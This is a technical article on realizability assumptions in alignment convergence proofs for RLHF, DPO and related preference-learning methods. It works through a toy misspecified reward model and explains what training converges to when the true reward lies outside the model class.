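# Realizability assumptions in alignment convergence proofs, and what learning converges to when they fail

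## What realizability is and what a convergence guarantee promises

In machine learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the right answer to a learning problem is among those the training procedure can output. Many proofs in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, depend on it. A common way to align a language model is to collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and train the model to produce responses like the better ones. Theorists have proved that several such procedures converge to the intended result as the amount of data grows. Many of these proofs assume that the set training searches contains the true reward behind the judgments, the true pattern of human preference or the ideal behaviour of the model. If it doesn't, training will often still converge, but to a different result.

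### A reward model with one feature out of two

Suppose that people judge answers by two features. An answer is either detailed or terse, and either accurate or inaccurate. Detail is worth 1 point to them and accuracy 2, so the true reward of an answer $y$ is

$$r^*(y) = d(y) + 2a(y),$$

where $d(y)$ is 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a terse one, and $a(y)$ is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one. A developer wants to learn this reward from human comparisons. The developer's reward model, the function that gives each answer a score, has one adjustable number $w$ and takes only detail as input:

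$$r_w(y) = w\,d(y).$$

The *model class* is the set of functions or distributions that a training procedure can output. Here it contains one function $r_w$ for each real number $w$. *Realizability* would mean that one of these functions is the true reward. None of them is, because the true reward is 2 points higher for an accurate terse answer than for an inaccurate terse one, while every $r_w$ gives the two the same score. This failure is called *misspecification*.

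People do not always pick the better of two answers. The *Bradley–Terry model*, the usual assumption about how they pick, makes the probability depend on the gap in reward:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r^*(y) - r^*(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 1 point gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 points gives it 95%. Now let every comparison in the training data set a detailed answer against a terse one. In a random half of them the two answers are equally accurate (gap 1), and in the rest only the detailed answer is accurate (gap 3). Detailed answers then win 84.2% of the time. The reward model predicts $\sigma(w)$ for every one of these comparisons, so the best fit sets $\sigma(w)$ equal to the observed win rate, and with unlimited data $w$ settles at $\log(0.842/0.158) \approx 1.67$. The true weight on detail is 1. Detail has picked up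 part of the credit for accuracy, because the two go together in the data. (The case is invented, and all its figures are own arithmetic.)

With 100 comparisons, the fitted $w$ scatters around 1.67 with a standard error of about 0.27, which falls to about 0.027 with 10,000 comparisons. This is *statistical error*, the part due to finite data. *Approximation error* is the error of the best member of the class, and more data do not reduce it. It can be measured in log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. The best member, $r_{1.67}$, has an expected log loss about 0.050 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher per comparison than the true probabilities. This expected extra loss is called the *KL divergence*, written $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the one used to predict. It is not symmetric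 in $p$ and $q$.

Approximation error also depends on which comparisons the data contain. If the developer had matched every pair for accuracy, $w$ would settle at 1 and the extra loss would be zero. The class would be just as misspecified, since it still could not distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones, but the data would contain no evidence of this. Such data lack *coverage*, meaning that the training comparisons do not include the responses that the trained system may produce.

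Real reward models have many more inputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard construction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model turns the prompt and response into a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, with 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3, and a final layer computes the score $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. If only the weights $\eta$ are free, fitting the reward is logistic regression on feature differences, which is the toy case with a longer vector. Theorists who work with such models often assume, as *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) does, that some parameter $\theta^*$ exists for which the true reward is exactly linear in the features. Having thousands of features instead of one makes this assumption more plausible but does not guarantee it. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states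 explicitly that the true rewards must lie in the span of a fixed, known feature map, which may be a frozen neural network, and that fitting a linear layer on top of the map does not establish that they do.

### From comparisons to a policy

The developer uses the reward model only as a means to a *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the language model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training starts from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model before preference training. The data are triples of a prompt $x$, the response $y^+$ a person chose, and the response $y^-$ the person rejected.

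*Two-stage RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) first fits a reward model by minimising the log loss of the Bradley–Terry predictions,

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

This loss depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding an offset $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons can determine the reward only up to such an offset. "The true reward is in the class" therefore means that some reward function in the class has the same differences as the true reward.

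The second stage trains the policy against the fitted reward, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that $\pi$ generates; neither of its arguments is a truth here, and the trained policy comes first. If $\pi$ may be any distribution at all, the maximiser has a closed form, in which the exponential of the reward reweights the reference policy and a sum $Z(x)$ normalises the result:

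$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

We can check this by substituting the formula for $\pi_r$ into the objective, which for each prompt becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only at $\pi = \pi_r$.

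In the case above, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one detailed and inaccurate (true reward 1), the other terse and accurate (true reward 2). The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and $\beta = 1$. With the true reward, the formula raises the accurate answer's probability to 73%. With the fitted reward $1.67\,d(y)$, it lowers that probability to 16%. Training on the fitted reward therefore reduces the average true reward on this prompt from 1.50 to 1.16, whereas the ideal policy would raise it to 1.73.

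The other main route skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the closed form for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels from every comparison. What remains, $\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, is the *implicit reward* of a policy. *DPO* (direct preference optimization) puts it where the reward model stood and fits the policy straight to the comparisons:

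$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still has a model class, which consists of the implicit rewards of the policies that the network can express. Suppose the developer trains policies of the form $\pi_w \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,w\,d(y)/\beta}$. The difference in implicit reward between two answers is then $w$ times their difference in detail. This makes the DPO loss the same function of $w$ as the reward-model loss, so $w$ again goes to 1.67 and DPO learns the same wrong reward as the reward model.

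Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables loses no generality, because each class of equivalent rewards has a policy that represents it. Their proof allows that policy to be any distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompt–response pairs, so it can express only some of those distributions. If the true reward is among the model's implicit rewards, DPO finds the same policy as two-stage RLHF with that reward. Otherwise, the policy DPO finds depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

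### Three things that "converges" can mean

Papers use the word "converges" for three different guarantees: that training reaches the lowest point of its loss, that the estimate settles as data accumulate, or that the estimate settles on the correct answer.

A guarantee that training reaches a minimum of the loss is a claim about an algorithm and a fixed dataset. In the toy case the loss is convex in $w$, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes converges to the minimum if one exists. There would be no minimum if detailed answers won every comparison in the sample, because the loss would keep falling as $w$ grew. With a neural network the loss is not convex, and training may stop somewhere other than the lowest point. None of this depends on how the labels were produced, so the optimiser would behave identically on the same labels whether they came from $r^*$ or from coin flips.

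The claim that the estimate settles as data grow is about sampling, and again it doesn't require the truth to be in the class. It does require comparisons from a stable source, an expected loss with a single minimum, and some technical conditions. The toy estimate meets these requirements and settles at 1.67. Such a limit is called the *pseudo-true parameter*, and a later section explains how to find it in general.

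Only the claim that learning settles on the intended point requires realizability. Every estimate is a member of the class, so its limit is either a member or something that members approach arbitrarily closely. The limit therefore cannot be a truth that lies at a distance from every member. If the class contains the true probabilities, they minimize the expected log loss, because no prediction has a lower one. If they are also the only minimum, an estimate that settles must settle there. Realizability is necessary for this claim but not sufficient, because the comparisons must also cover the differences that matter and people must choose in the way that the preference model assumes.

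Statisticians call an estimator *consistent* when it converges to the true value. Rafailov and colleagues therefore make the strongest of the three claims when they write that DPO inherits consistency from the Bradley–Terry model "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution", and whether the claim holds depends mostly on that assumption.

When the truth lies outside the model class, training still finds the member of the class that best predicts the comparisons. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), which proves its own results under exact realizability, notes that once the ideal policy is outside the class, fit to the preferences determines the limit, which need not be the member closest to the ideal. The two can be far apart, as the toy case shows. On the prompt with the two answers, $w = -1$ would give exactly the ideal policy, 73% for the accurate answer.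 That value is in the model class, but training on the developer's comparisons moves $w$ away from it.

### Correct specification and agnostic learning

Statisticians met the problem first, under the name of correct specification. Aris Spanos (2023) traces it to R. A. Fisher, who in 1922 made the choice of a hypothetical population the starting point of inference and asked for "a rigorous and objective test of the adequacy" of that choice. Halbert White (1982) worked out what maximum likelihood does when the choice is wrong. The estimator still converges to a well-defined limit, but that limit may or may not be right for the parameters the analyst cares about, and the standard significance tests are no longer valid. The developer who matches every pair for accuracy gets the right weight on detail by luck, although the reward as a whole is wrong. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph,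 describes this approach as giving up convergence to the truth and asking only for convergence to the best approximation. His notebook *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) adds that there are very few situations in which we should think our models are well-specified.

Learning theory reached a similar place from computer science. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" learning, the labels come from some function in a known class, so an error of zero is possible in principle. This is the *realizable* setting. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, called these assumptions about the target one of the model's major limitations. Building on work by David Haussler, they asked what a learner can promise with almost no assumption about where the labels come from. They took the word "agnostic" from its root, "not known".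 An *agnostic guarantee* compares the output $\hat h$ with the best member of a class $H$:

$$\text{error}(\hat h) \;\le\; \min_{h\in H}\,\text{error}(h) + \varepsilon \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

The sample size controls $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but does not affect the minimum. If a perfect predictor would have zero error, the minimum equals the approximation error.

Dropping the realizability assumption mostly does not make learning much harder in terms of data. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives a three-line procedure that turns a learner for the realizable setting into an agnostic one for the same class of yes-or-no classifiers, using roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as many labelled examples. But for some simple classes, such as half-spaces (rules that split the inputs with a flat boundary), learning is computationally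 easy in the realizable setting and NP-hard in the agnostic one.

The equivalence concerns whether a learner can find the best member of a class, not how good that member is. If the developer of the toy reward model kept $w$ within a fixed range, so that the log loss stayed bounded, an agnostic guarantee would hold for the model. With enough comparisons, the fitted model would predict them almost as well as the best $w$ in the range, which is about 0.050 nats short of perfect. The policy trained on the fitted model would still give the inaccurate answer 84% of the time.

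## How to find the realizability assumptions in a proof

A theorem can depend on a realizability assumption that isn't in its statement, so a reader who checks only the listed conditions can miss it. The first theorem in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* shows that, with enough prompts, the true reward parameter $\theta^*$ is very likely the only point in a large region where training can come to rest. The only assumption named in the theorem is about how much the features vary. But $\theta^*$ exists only because of an earlier assumption in the paper that the true reward is linear in the features.

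### Four steps

1. List every "true" object in the theorem and in the definitions behind it. Authors usually mark these with a star ($r^*$, $\pi^*$, $\theta^*$, $P^*$) or with words such as "ground truth", "optimal", "expert", "oracle" and "equilibrium".
2. For each object, find the set in which the authors place it, and compare that set with what the training procedure can output.
3. Find the line of the proof that needs the object to be in the set. It is often a comparison ("the loss of the trained model is no higher than the loss of the truth") or a substitution that writes the truth in the notation of the class ("$r^* = \theta^{*\top}\phi$").
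4. Put the best member of the class in the place of the truth and redo that line. Extra terms will appear. Check whether they shrink with more data, and what multiplies them.

The third step takes the most work, because authors do not always cite the assumption at the line that uses it.

### A worked case: DPO with fresh comparisons

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence theorem for on-policy DPO, which collects new data in each of $K$ rounds instead of fitting one fixed dataset as ordinary DPO does. In each round, the current policy produces $n$ pairs of responses, an annotator picks the better response in each pair, and the algorithm minimises the DPO loss on those $n$ comparisons to get the next policy. The loss uses the original reference policy in every round.

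The paper has four starred objects: the true preference probabilities $P^*$, the reward $r^*$ behind them, the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises $r^*$ minus the KL penalty, and that policy's parameter vector $\theta^*$. Kim and colleagues also assume that the annotator, who has no starred symbol, chooses exactly according to $P^*$, and note that otherwise the learned preferences converge to the annotator's.

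They make four numbered assumptions.

- *Bradley–Terry preferences.* Some reward function $r^*$, of any shape, generates $P^*$ through the sigmoid.
- *Realizability.* The target policy lies in the linear softmax class, that is, $\pi^* = \pi_{\theta^*}$ with $\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$ and $\|\theta^*\| \le R$. The feature vectors $\phi(x,y)$ have length at most 1.
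- *Covariance.* Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance of the features among the responses that $\pi$ gives to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Then $V(\pi^*)$ has no eigenvalue below some $\lambda > 0$. In other words, the target policy's responses vary in every direction of feature space.
- *Coverage growth.* Let $C(r)$ be the smallest number for which $V(\pi^*) \preceq C(r)\,V(\pi_\theta)$ for every $\theta$ within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It measures how badly a policy at that distance can cover the target. Its square root must be convex in $r$, or satisfy a somewhat weaker condition. This asks for little, since any convenient upper bound may replace $C$, and $e^{2r}$ always works.

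The realizability assumption about the policy is the linear-reward assumption in other notation. The closed form for the ideal policy shows that $\pi^*$ is in the class exactly when $r^*(x,y) = \beta\,\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y) + c(x)$ and the length of $\theta^*$ is within the limit. (Kim and colleagues write $\gamma$ for $\beta$.) If the reward is $w^\top\phi$, then $\theta^* = w/\beta$, so halving the penalty $\beta$ doubles the length of $\theta^*$. With $\|w\| = 1$ and $R = 10$, the target is in the class at $\beta = 0.1$ and outside it at $\beta = 0.05$ (own arithmetic). A developer can therefore break realizability by lowering $\beta$, without changing the people or the features.

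**The result.** Suppose the current parameters are within $r_k$ of $\theta^*$. Kim and colleagues show that, with high probability, the next ones are within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

and $A$ collects the dimension $d$, $\lambda$, $\beta$, $R$ and a logarithm. A closer policy produces more informative comparisons, which bring the next policy closer still. If $n$ is large enough, the distance shrinks geometrically, by at least a constant factor $\eta < 1$ per round, until it reaches a floor of order $\sqrt{A/n}$. With $R = 5$, $C(r) = e^{2r}$ and $A/n = 0.000284$, the bounds on the distance run 5, 2.5, 0.21, 0.021, 0.017, 0.017 (own arithmetic).

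Any offline method that only uses comparisons between the reference policy's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case to reach a distance $\varepsilon$, where $C = C(R)$. On-policy DPO needs about $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger. Both figures assume $\beta$ is about $1/R$ and omit constants and some logarithms. The short version of the result, $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, also omits the $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term. With $C = 20{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline methods need 2 million samples and on-policy DPO needs 78,000. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, offline methods need 200 million and on-policy DPO needs 250,000, because $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ is now the larger term (own arithmetic).

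The offline lower bound still holds without realizability. Kim and colleagues prove it with hard targets from inside the class, and allowing more targets cannot improve the worst case. This argument does not extend to the on-policy upper bound, so they have shown that on-policy training has an advantage only when the target is in the class.

**Where the proof uses membership.** The new policy $\hat\pi$ minimises the loss $L$ over the class, and so

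$$L(\hat\pi) \le L(\pi^*).$$

This holds because $\pi^*$ is one of the candidates. The proof does not cite the realizability assumption at this line. The name appears only later, where Kim and colleagues chain the rounds together and start the chain at distance $R$. Without membership, we can compare $\hat\pi$ only with the best member $\bar\pi$ of the class:

$$L(\hat\pi) \le L(\bar\pi) = L(\pi^*) + \big[L(\bar\pi) - L(\pi^*)\big].$$

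The bracket is $n\Delta$ on average, where $\Delta$ is the KL divergence from the true preference probabilities (first argument) to those of $\bar\pi$, on the pairs the current policy produces. When the proof divides by $n$, the statistical terms shrink but $\Delta$ remains. In the toy case with one feature out of two, $\Delta$ was 0.050 nats. With 10,000 comparisons, the fitted model's loss is therefore about 500 nats higher than the truth's, but the proof requires it to be no higher.

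Membership enters again when the proof turns errors in predicted win rates into a distance between parameters. Kim and colleagues write the reward error of the trained policy as $\beta(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top\phi$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If $r^*$ is not linear in the features, a residual $g(x,y)$ remains that no weights reproduce, and there is no $\theta^*$ to be close to. We can measure the distance to the parameters $\bar\theta$ of the best member instead, and let $C$ and $\lambda$ refer to that member. The same steps then give

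$$\|\hat\theta - \bar\theta\| \le \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{C(r_k)}{\lambda}}\;(e + s),$$

where $e$ is the standard deviation of the fitted policy's reward error and $s$ that of the residual, both over the current policy's responses. (This repair is the present derivation, not the paper's.)

The factor in front can be very large. Take $R = 5$, $\beta = 0.2$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $C(r) = e^{2r}$. True rewards can then differ by up to 2 points within the class. In the first round the factor is about 7,400, so a residual of 0.001 points adds 7.4 to the bound, which is more than the starting distance of 5. Once coverage is perfect, the factor is 50 and the same residual adds 0.05. These are worst cases that the inequality permits. On one fixed distribution of comparisons, the fit would settle on the member of the class that is best for that distribution. But on-policy training changes the distribution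 every round, and the best member changes with it.

Kim and colleagues address all this in one remark, writing that if the target is not realizable, "our results can still be modified to include an additive error term." They concede that without the assumption, the theorem no longer gives convergence to $\pi^*$, only to within some distance of it, and more samples and rounds need not reduce that distance. They do not calculate the distance for DPO, and by the derivation above it can be large enough that the argument fails in the first round.

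Another theorem in the same paper includes such a term explicitly. It covers reward distillation, in which a policy learns to reproduce the reward differences of an existing reward model. The final error is at most the largest of three terms: one that falls as $1/n$, one that falls geometrically with the number of rounds, and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, the gap between the reward model and the true reward. Neither samples nor rounds affect $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. Kim and colleagues still assume that the policy class can express both the true reward and the reward model. If it cannot express the reward model, they say, the $1/n$ rate slows to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so misspecification can slow convergence as well as reduce accuracy.

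Their experiments do not test the assumption. On a general chat task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on-policy DPO's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 39.8% to 43.2% to 45.4% over three rounds, while off-policy DPO reached 41.3%. We would expect a rise like this whether the policy was approaching $\pi^*$ or another policy better than the initial one.

### The forms the assumption takes

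**Reward in a linear span.** Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, gave an early and much-used version. They assume a linear reward whose $\theta^*$ has bounded length. Maximum likelihood on $n$ comparisons with $d$ features then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le \text{const}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

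The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average outer product of the feature differences in the data, so this distance counts only the directions that the comparisons tested. Because of this restriction, Zhu and colleagues can construct cases where the reward is in the class but the policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward still falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large $n$ is. They note in a footnote that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model they use as their example, can also train the features during reward learning, and that they hold the features fixed to simplify the analysis.

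*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* warns in a note on scope that fitting a linear layer does not establish realizability, and that the maximum-likelihood bound does not automatically apply to reward models whose features are trained along with the final layer. Most of the paper's later argument still works with another reward model if there is a bound on that model's error across all responses. When the model is misspecified, the bound must include approximation error. The paper also has two groups of people, so realizability must hold for both, with the same features spanning both groups' rewards.

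Linearity has a more surprising effect in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, where it helps guarantee exact recovery of $\theta^*$ from a finite number of prompts. Exact recovery is possible because the setting provides true rewards without noise, and because a linear reward makes the same $\theta^*$ optimal for every prompt, and therefore for any sample of prompts. If no $\theta$ is optimal for every prompt, the optimum for a sample is a compromise that depends on which prompts the developer drew, and exact recovery is no longer possible.

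**The preference link.** Papers often state the Bradley–Terry model separately from realizability, as in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), where the two are consecutive numbered assumptions. But the Bradley–Terry model is itself a realizability assumption, because it requires that some reward function generate the true preference probabilities. Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, but a reward function has to produce all 45 rates from only nine free differences. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time (own arithmetic). No reward function can produce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. When annotators rank several responses at once, Zhu and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the same assumption to rankings.

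**The ideal policy.** Some proofs do not use a reward. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows cyclic preferences, so it does not need Bradley–Terry. Its target is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that scores at least one half against every opponent after KL penalties are counted. The paper assumes that the policy class is finite and contains both the reference policy and the equilibrium. It also assumes closure under the update, meaning that the class contains each policy's ideal successor unless that policy is already very close to the equilibrium.

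Their measure of success also depends on the class, because it is the gap between what the best opponent *in the class* can achieve against the policy and what the policy can achieve against that opponent. If the equilibrium were outside the class, a policy elsewhere could still beat the trained one even when the gap is small. So the reader should look for the class in the conclusion as well as in the assumptions.

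As with linear rewards, membership alone is not enough. Nan and colleagues construct a case that meets all their assumptions, yet a standard iterative method makes no real progress until the number of samples is exponential in $1/\beta$. By their formula, at $\beta = 0.01$ the method has a 90% chance of making no real progress through about 1.8 billion comparisons (own arithmetic).

**The demonstrator.** In imitation learning, the true object is the person or system whose behaviour the learner copies. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, assumes that the demonstrator chooses each course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is the Plackett–Luce model again. They bound the number of demonstrations needed, assuming as before that the reward is linear in known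 features.

Direct imitation fits a policy to the demonstrations by log loss, without learning a reward. A proof that this policy converges to the demonstrator typically includes the claim that its loss is no higher than the demonstrator's. This is the comparison from the DPO proof, with the demonstrator in place of $\pi^*$. The claim fails if the demonstrator acts on information that the learner never receives. For example, a driver may brake because of a sound. If the learner has only a camera, its class contains no policy that brakes for the same reason, and more driving data will not add one.

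**Prior weight on the truth.** A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior weight for each. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, 1993) studies players of a repeated game who form beliefs about each other's strategies in this way and respond optimally to those beliefs. A player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if the prior gives positive weight to the strategies the opponents actually use. Under this condition, the players come to predict the course of play accurately, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer also prove the result under a weaker condition, absolute continuity, which requires the player's beliefs to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the actual game.

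The line that uses the grain of truth is short. Let the true hypothesis $\mu$ have prior weight $w$. The learner predicts with the weighted average $\xi$ of all its hypotheses, so for every sequence of observations $h$,

$$\xi(h) \ge w\,\mu(h), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \log\mu(h) - \log\xi(h) \le \log\frac{1}{w}.$$

The learner's total extra log loss, over any number of observations, is at most $\log(1/w)$. For a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 6.9 nats. If $w = 0$, the bound is infinite, so it gives no guarantee, although the posterior will often still converge.

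The condition is hard to satisfy in a game because the opponents are learning too. Each player's list of possible opponent strategies has to include ones that depend on the opponents' beliefs about that player.

### Assumptions that do not look like assumptions

A *tabular* policy has a separate adjustable number for each pair of prompt and response. It can represent any distribution with full support, so assuming a tabular policy already guarantees that the ideal policy is in the class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens (own arithmetic), and a table does not generalize from one response to another. Kim and colleagues object to an earlier proof of very fast convergence for online DPO, by Shi, Zhou and Du, because it relies on tabular policies, which they call unrealistic for large prompt and response spaces. The proof also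 relies on exact gradients.

Other proofs let the policy class be the set of all policies. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* does this, but it moves the restriction to a "Policy Improvement Oracle", a procedure assumed to return the exact ideal policy for any reward. The paper calls exact evaluation of such policies a substantial assumption for unrestricted language generation, though it can be practical when the list of candidate responses is finite.

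The phrase *sufficient capacity*, or "a large enough class", states a realizability assumption. Nan and colleagues describe their closure assumption as a guarantee that the class is "large enough" to contain the updates. Enlarging a network does not supply a missing input, but readers tend to take these phrases as claims about network size, which developers can increase. In the toy case, suppose the developer replaced $w\,d(y)$ with a network of any size that still received only detail as input. The network could give only two scores, one for detailed answers and one for terse ones, and on the same comparisons the difference between them would again settle at 1.67.

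*Zero attainable loss* is also a realizability assumption. Kim and colleagues propose two versions of reward distillation and remark that they are equivalent "in the realizable setting where zero loss is achieved". The loss measures how far the policy's implicit reward differences are from those of the reward model, and it can be zero only if some policy in the class matches every difference measured on the data. If no policy does, the two versions still agree under squared error, but under other losses they can produce different policies.

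When human choices are noisy, the corresponding statement is that the loss reaches its lowest possible value, which is above zero. In the toy case that value is 0.387 nats per comparison, but the lowest loss the reward model can reach is 0.437 (my own arithmetic).

| True object | Usual wording | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward is linear in known features, with a parameter of bounded length | Anything people value that the features do not record; preferences stronger than the bound allows |
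| Preference probabilities | Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model | Cycles; win rates that no single set of scores can produce |
| Annotator | The preference oracle is exact | Annotators, human or AI, whose choices differ from those of the people the system is meant to serve |
| Ideal policy | $\pi^* \in \Pi$; the optimal policy is realizable | Targets that the network cannot express, including targets that a smaller $\beta$ pushes past the length limit |
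| Ideal next policy | Mirror descent realizability; closure under the update | Classes that contain the final target but not the steps towards it |
| Demonstrator | The expert policy is in the class; the expert chooses in proportion to exponentiated reward | Demonstrators who use information the learner lacks, or who make mistakes the model of choice does not allow |
| True hypothesis of a Bayesian learner | The prior has a grain of truth; the truth has positive prior weight | Every environment that is not on the learner's list |
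| Any of these, unstated | Tabular policies; all policies; sufficient capacity; zero attainable loss | Networks that share parameters across prompts; models with missing inputs |

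## What a misspecified learner converges to

A learner trained by log loss converges to the member of its class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The derivation takes a few lines. Let the observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ come from a true distribution $p$, and let the class consist of distributions $q_\theta$. Maximum likelihood picks the $\theta$ with the lowest average log loss,

$$L_n(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log q_\theta(z_i).$$

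As $n$ grows, the law of large numbers takes this average to its expectation under $p$. Adding and subtracting $\log p(z)$ splits the expectation in two:

$$L_n(\theta)\;\to\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[-\log q_\theta(z)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[-\log p(z)\big]}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\frac{p(z)}{q_\theta(z)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)}.$$

The entropy is the loss that would remain with perfect predictions, and $\theta$ has no effect on it. The best parameter in the limit is therefore

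$$\bar\theta = \arg\min_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta).$$

This $\bar\theta$ is the pseudo-true parameter, and $q_{\bar\theta}$ is the *KL projection* of the truth onto the class, with the truth as the first argument of the divergence. In the toy reward model with only one of the two features, the entropy was 0.387 nats and the smallest possible KL divergence was 0.050 nats.

The law of large numbers gives the limit of the average loss for each $\theta$ separately. For the minimiser to converge, the average loss must approach its limit uniformly across the class, and that limit must have a unique minimum. Peter Huber proved a convergence theorem of this kind in 1967 without assuming that the truth is in the class, and White developed the theory for econometrics under the name quasi-maximum likelihood.

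A reward model models only the choice between two responses, not where the prompts and responses come from. Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* extends Andersen's 1970 results on conditional maximum likelihood to misspecified models, which White had studied. For a reward model, the limit is the same as above, except that the KL divergence is averaged over the prompts and response pairs in the data.

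$H(p)$ is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' expected log losses equals the difference between their KL divergences from the truth (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*). A developer can therefore use held-out comparisons to estimate which of two reward models is closer to the truth, but not how close either one is, because nobody knows $H(p)$. For example, a loss of 0.437 nats could come from a poor model or from a perfect model of people who choose inconsistently.

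### Bradley–Terry training as a projection

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out the projection for comparison data in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They assume nothing about the process behind the labels, so the preferences may even be cyclic. For a prompt $x$ and a pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, let $\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the true probability that $y$ wins, and let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts and pairs in the data. Their Theorem 5.2 states that the expected Bradley–Terry loss of a reward function $r$ is

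$$L(r) = C + \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big].$$

Each argument of the KL divergence here denotes a Bernoulli distribution with that probability, and $C$ does not depend on $r$. The original has an extra constant factor to allow for responses compared with themselves. The proof applies the split into entropy and KL divergence to each pair, then averages over pairs. The theorem also covers DPO, with the implicit reward in place of $r$.

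Training thus projects the win rates onto those the reward class can produce, weighting each pair by its share of the comparisons. If some reward in the class reproduces all the win rates, training recovers them, but only for pairs that occur in the data. Otherwise, the errors fall where they add least to the loss, and where that is depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

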